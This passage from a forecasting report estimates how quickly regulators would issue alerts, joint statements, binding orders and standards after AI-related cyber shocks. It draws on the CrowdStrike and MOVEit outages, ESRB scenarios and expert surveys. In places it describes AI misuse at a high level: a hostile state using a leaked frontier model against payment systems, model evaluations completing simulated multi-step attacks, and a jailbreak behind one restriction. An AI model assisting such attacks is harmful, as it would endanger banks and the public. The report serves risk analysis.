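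On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike caused an outage, with no attacker involved, by sending its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to CISA's *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024). CISA published its first alert at 11:30 that morning, Washington time, and kept updating it until 6 August. Euronews (2024) reported that ENISA was in continuous contact with EU member states on the first day.

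The ESRB later called the outage the largest operational incident in history and cited estimates that it cost the 500 largest American companies more than $5 billion. British financial firms fared fairly well, and the FCA's *CrowdStrike outage* reports minimal harm to consumers. The regulator published its lessons from the outage on 31 October, 104 days after it happened, and told firms to prepare for "severe but plausible" disruptions, according to Reuters' *UK finance firms told to beef up buffers against CrowdStrike-like events* (2024).

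| Response | Median from the table | MOVEit | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alert | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Parallel action | 7.5 | 2 | No reliable date |
| Joint action | 42 | None known | None known |
| Binding order | 3 | 2 | None known |
| Attribution | 180 | 7 | Does not apply |

The rates for alerts fit well, as does the rate for orders after MOVEit. The lack of an order after CrowdStrike is easy to explain because the company had already released a fix. The attribution rate fits poorly, because MOVEit involved a criminal gang that no government had to confront. All four attributions in the table accused a state, so the 180-day median applies only to attributions to states.

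The original estimate that 84% of shocks lead to joint action within a year looks too high. At that rate, the chance of two misses in a row would be only about one in forty. Adding both cases to the calculation moves the median from day 42 to day 123.

Counting the EU as one jurisdiction, as in the tally of supervisory warnings, lowers the early figures much more, because most of the joint texts that appeared within a week came from EU bodies.

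| Chance of joint action within | Original 11 cases | With MOVEit and CrowdStrike | Original 11 cases, EU as one jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 days | 38% | 32% | 9% |
| 30 days | 48% | 40% | 29% |
| 90 days | 58% | 49% | 39% |
| 365 days | 84% | 68% | 52% |

The middle column is the better starting point for a forecast because it includes more cases and depends less on which shocks became well known. A forecast that uses it should keep counting EU-wide texts as joint action.

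### What other forecasters have published

Published forecasts mostly concern attacks, not how governments would respond to them. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reports a small survey of cyber security experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. Between 17 and 21 people answered each round. They considered a world in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write the kind of attack code behind WannaCry and NotPetya, and in which anyone can download the models without safeguards. Under those assumptions, the median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled.

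The median expert expected AI to reach that level in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Both forecasts predate Mythos Preview, and Halstead and Righetti now consider them conservative.

The survey also asked about giving trusted defenders a four-month head start before general release, and several respondents doubted that this would be enough. The dates of past joint actions support that doubt. With MOVEit and CrowdStrike included, the median is day 123, just after such a head start would end.

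In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of how AI changes the number, success and cost of cyberattacks. AI systems of the time increased the total risk in seven of them. The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions yet, and its models do not include government responses.

Forecasts about governments are rarer. In December 2025, forecasters on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* page gave a 1% chance that the United States would enact substantive AI legislation before 1 January 2026, mainly because only about 20 days were left. Prediction markets also cover companies. On 10 October 2026, Polymarket traders gave a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing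 AI training this month* (2026). Nobody appears to have published a forecast of joint international action after an AI cyber shock.

### The ESRB's three scenarios

In its July 2026 note on frontier AI, the ESRB described three ways the danger could reach the financial system. It assigned them no probabilities and warned against reading them as predictions.

In the mildest scenario, criminals use AI to rob small banks, other lenders and cryptocurrency firms, but no single attack threatens the whole financial system. One bank fails and several cryptocurrency firms suffer catastrophic losses. Customers of small banks move their money to larger ones, and rating agencies downgrade the small banks, which then pay more to borrow.

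In the second scenario, a few powerful states use restricted AI models to spy on Europe's large banks and financial authorities, breaking into most of these institutions within three months. The banks notice oddities but dismiss them as noise. Payments keep working while competitors abroad profit from stolen plans.

In the most severe scenario, a hostile state obtains a frontier model and gets into the systems that clear and settle payments. When it fears discovery, it attacks all of them at once, spreads false information to frighten the public, and leaks the model so that criminals can join in.

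All three scenarios assume weak coordination. In the first, the EU has no coordinated response. In the second, it takes only isolated steps, and in the third, it has no shared system for circulating signs of an attack. This assumption makes sense in an exercise meant to expose weaknesses, but it is more pessimistic than the record, since EU bodies agreed on a text about PHP within two days. The scenarios can therefore help in choosing what to forecast, but not in estimating how quickly regulators would coordinate.

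The espionage scenario is also impossible to forecast in days, because it has no day 0 until somebody discovers the intruders. The three situations below can be dated. The first is the announcement of a model, which could come before any of the ESRB's scenarios. The second is a wave of attacks through one program, the kind of shared weakness that worries the ESRB. The third is a smaller version of the ESRB's most severe scenario.

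The percentages in the next three tables are this report's estimates. They assume the situation has occurred and count only public responses. A new standard counts only if work on it began after day 0, which excludes the FSB's draft practices on AI.

### If a developer announces a much more capable model

In this situation, a company announces a model that is clearly better at hacking than any before it, and nobody has yet reported an attack that used it.

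| Own estimates | 1 day | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First alert | 30% | 65% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Joint action | 2% | 12% | 35% | 60% | 80% |
| Binding order | 3% | 15% | 28% | 45% | 65% |
| New standard | <1% | <1% | <1% | 1% | 4% |

Mythos Preview is the only close precedent, and the first written warning about it took 17 days. The forecast is for a faster first alert next time because authorities now have letters they can adapt. The estimated probability of a fast alert would be higher still without the risk of fatigue, since a third or fourth alarming announcement may get less attention than the first. GPT-5.5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 all appeared within three months of Mythos Preview, and none is known to have prompted its own joint warning.

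The base rate for joint action within a week is 32%, but almost all of those cases involved a patch to install or a market about to open. A new AI model involves neither, so the one-week forecast is lower, at 12%. The 90-day forecast is above the base rate of 49%, because the G7, the G20 or the FSB will probably have met by then, and one sentence in a communiqué counts as joint action.

The forecast for binding orders is the most uncertain in the table. The three shocks most like this one produced no order within a week, but two of them led to one within 90 days. The US government restricted Fable 5 three days after its release, so the first-week probability should be above zero, though not far above, because officials in that case had a specific jailbreak to point to.

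The figures for a new standard are low because the procedure is long. The FSB's drafting on stablecoins took 180 days, and its median time for consultation and revision is 181 days. Together that is 361 days, which leaves four days in a year to agree that a standard is needed.

### If AI-driven attacks exploit one widely used program

Here attackers use AI to find or exploit a flaw in software as common as PHP or Log4j, and day 0 is the date the attacks become public.

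| Own estimates | 1 day | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First alert | 90% | 99% | >99% | >99% | >99% |
| Joint action | 12% | 55% | 68% | 75% | 83% |
| Binding order | 50% | 90% | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| New standard | <1% | <1% | <1% | <1% | 3% |

In all eight software and intrusion cases with a dated alert, including MOVEit and CrowdStrike, the alert came by day 1. The formula gives 90%, and there is no good reason to change that estimate.

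Orders came within a week in six of seven such cases, which gives an estimate of 78%. The exception was the CrowdStrike outage, which involved no attack and already had a fix. This scenario assumes real attacks, so CISA would have the evidence it normally needs for an order from the start, which raises the estimate to 90%.

Joint action is harder to predict. It came within a week in three of eight cases (Log4j, SharePoint and PHP), so the formula gives 40%. The estimate is higher because the EU's network has a procedure it has used repeatedly, and because AI-driven attacks would give governments more to explain than a routine patch. The main reason not to raise it further is MOVEit, which involved mass theft from organisations in many countries, yet national alerts seemed to be enough.

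This situation could arise soon. *Cyber Superstorms* counts about two crisis-level flaws a year since 2020, up from one every two years before that. If they arrive independently at that rate, the chance of at least one in any given year is 86%, though not every one would involve AI. *Cyber Superstorms* projects two or three a year in its most cautious AI scenario and eight to twelve in its most severe. It also notes that a second crisis can hit while defenders are still exhausted from the first. The officials who write the alerts can be exhausted too, so if shocks start to overlap, regulators may coordinate more slowly than the base rates suggest.

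Even this speed would not protect everyone. In 2025, criminals took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to others on the same network, according to CrowdStrike figures that Crisanto and colleagues cite. An alert on day 1 helps those the attackers have not yet reached.

### If attackers disrupt several banks at once

In the third situation, an attack stops customers of at least three large banks in two or more countries from making payments or reaching their accounts for a day or longer.

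| Own estimates | 1 day | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First alert | 90% | 99% | >99% | >99% | >99% |
| Joint action | 15% | 55% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Binding order | 35% | 70% | 85% | 92% | 96% |
| New standard | <1% | <1% | <1% | 1% | 6% |

Nothing like this has happened, so these figures depend more on judgement than the others. The nearest cases are the Credit Suisse emergency, which led to joint action in four days, and the CrowdStrike outage, which led to none. One success in two cases gives a 50% chance of joint action within a week. The G7 has run exercises for this kind of event, but their effect is unproven, so they justify only a small increase.

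The estimates rise quickly after the first week, to well above the base rate. Central banks would want to reassure depositors in several countries at once, and a joint statement takes little effort. They might also extend their dollar lending if banks stopped trusting one another.

Authorities issued binding orders within a week in two of the three nearest cases, SVB and Credit Suisse. The formula gives 60%, and the estimate is only somewhat higher than that because supervisors often instruct banks in private, and a confidential order would not count.

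A new standard is more likely here than in the other situations because politicians would be under more pressure. But even Basel III took 822 days, and the 2023 bank failures led to no new standard within a year.

### Two questions with exact terms

A forecast is worth scoring only if everyone can agree afterwards whether it came true. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) shows how much that agreement depends on the question's terms. It covered attacks on critical infrastructure in any G20 country. It opened on 19 December 2025, closed on 1 July 2026, and received 327 forecasts from 67 people.

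The question was open for 194 days, and governments have typically taken about 180 days to accuse a state of an attack. If the question required an official attribution before the deadline, an attack would have needed to become public in the first two weeks to have an even chance of counting. A "no" would then be stronger evidence about the pace of diplomacy than about the danger of AI.

The questions below avoid that problem because they are about actions whose dates governments publish. The second question uses the common industry severity score, which goes up to 10.

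| Term | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will at least three countries issue a joint text about a new AI model within 30 days? | Will CISA set a patching deadline within 7 days of AI-driven attacks? |
| Trigger | The first model announced in 2027 that, according to a report by Britain's AI Security Institute, completed a simulated multi-step cyber attack no earlier model had completed | The first flaw rated 9.0 or higher for which a software maker or national cyber agency confirms attacks in 2027 and says that attackers used AI to find or exploit it |
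| Day 0 | Date of the developer's public announcement | Date of the first public confirmation of attacks |
| Deadline | 23:59 UTC on day 30 | 23:59 UTC on day 7 |
| Resolves yes if | Public authorities of at least three countries issue one text that names the model or its developer and warns or advises about cyber risk | CISA has published a date by which federal civilian agencies must fix, disconnect or switch off the product |
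| Does not count | Separate national texts, however similar; texts from EU institutions alone, unless issued on behalf of all member states or their agencies | Advice without legal force; unpublished instructions |
| Void if | The institute's report does not appear by day 30, or no model qualifies | Nobody mentions AI publicly by day 7, or no flaw qualifies |
| Own estimate | 20% | 90% |

The first estimate is lower than the 35% for joint action within 30 days because the text has to name the model or the company. The G7's sentence of May 2026 would not have qualified because it came too late, on day 42, and referred only to "frontier AI models".

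The trigger in the first question also requires a model to pass a test that no earlier model has passed. Mythos Preview has completed both of the AI Security Institute's simulations. It finished the 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts and the seven-step attack on a power plant in three of ten. The institute will therefore need a harder simulation before the question can open.
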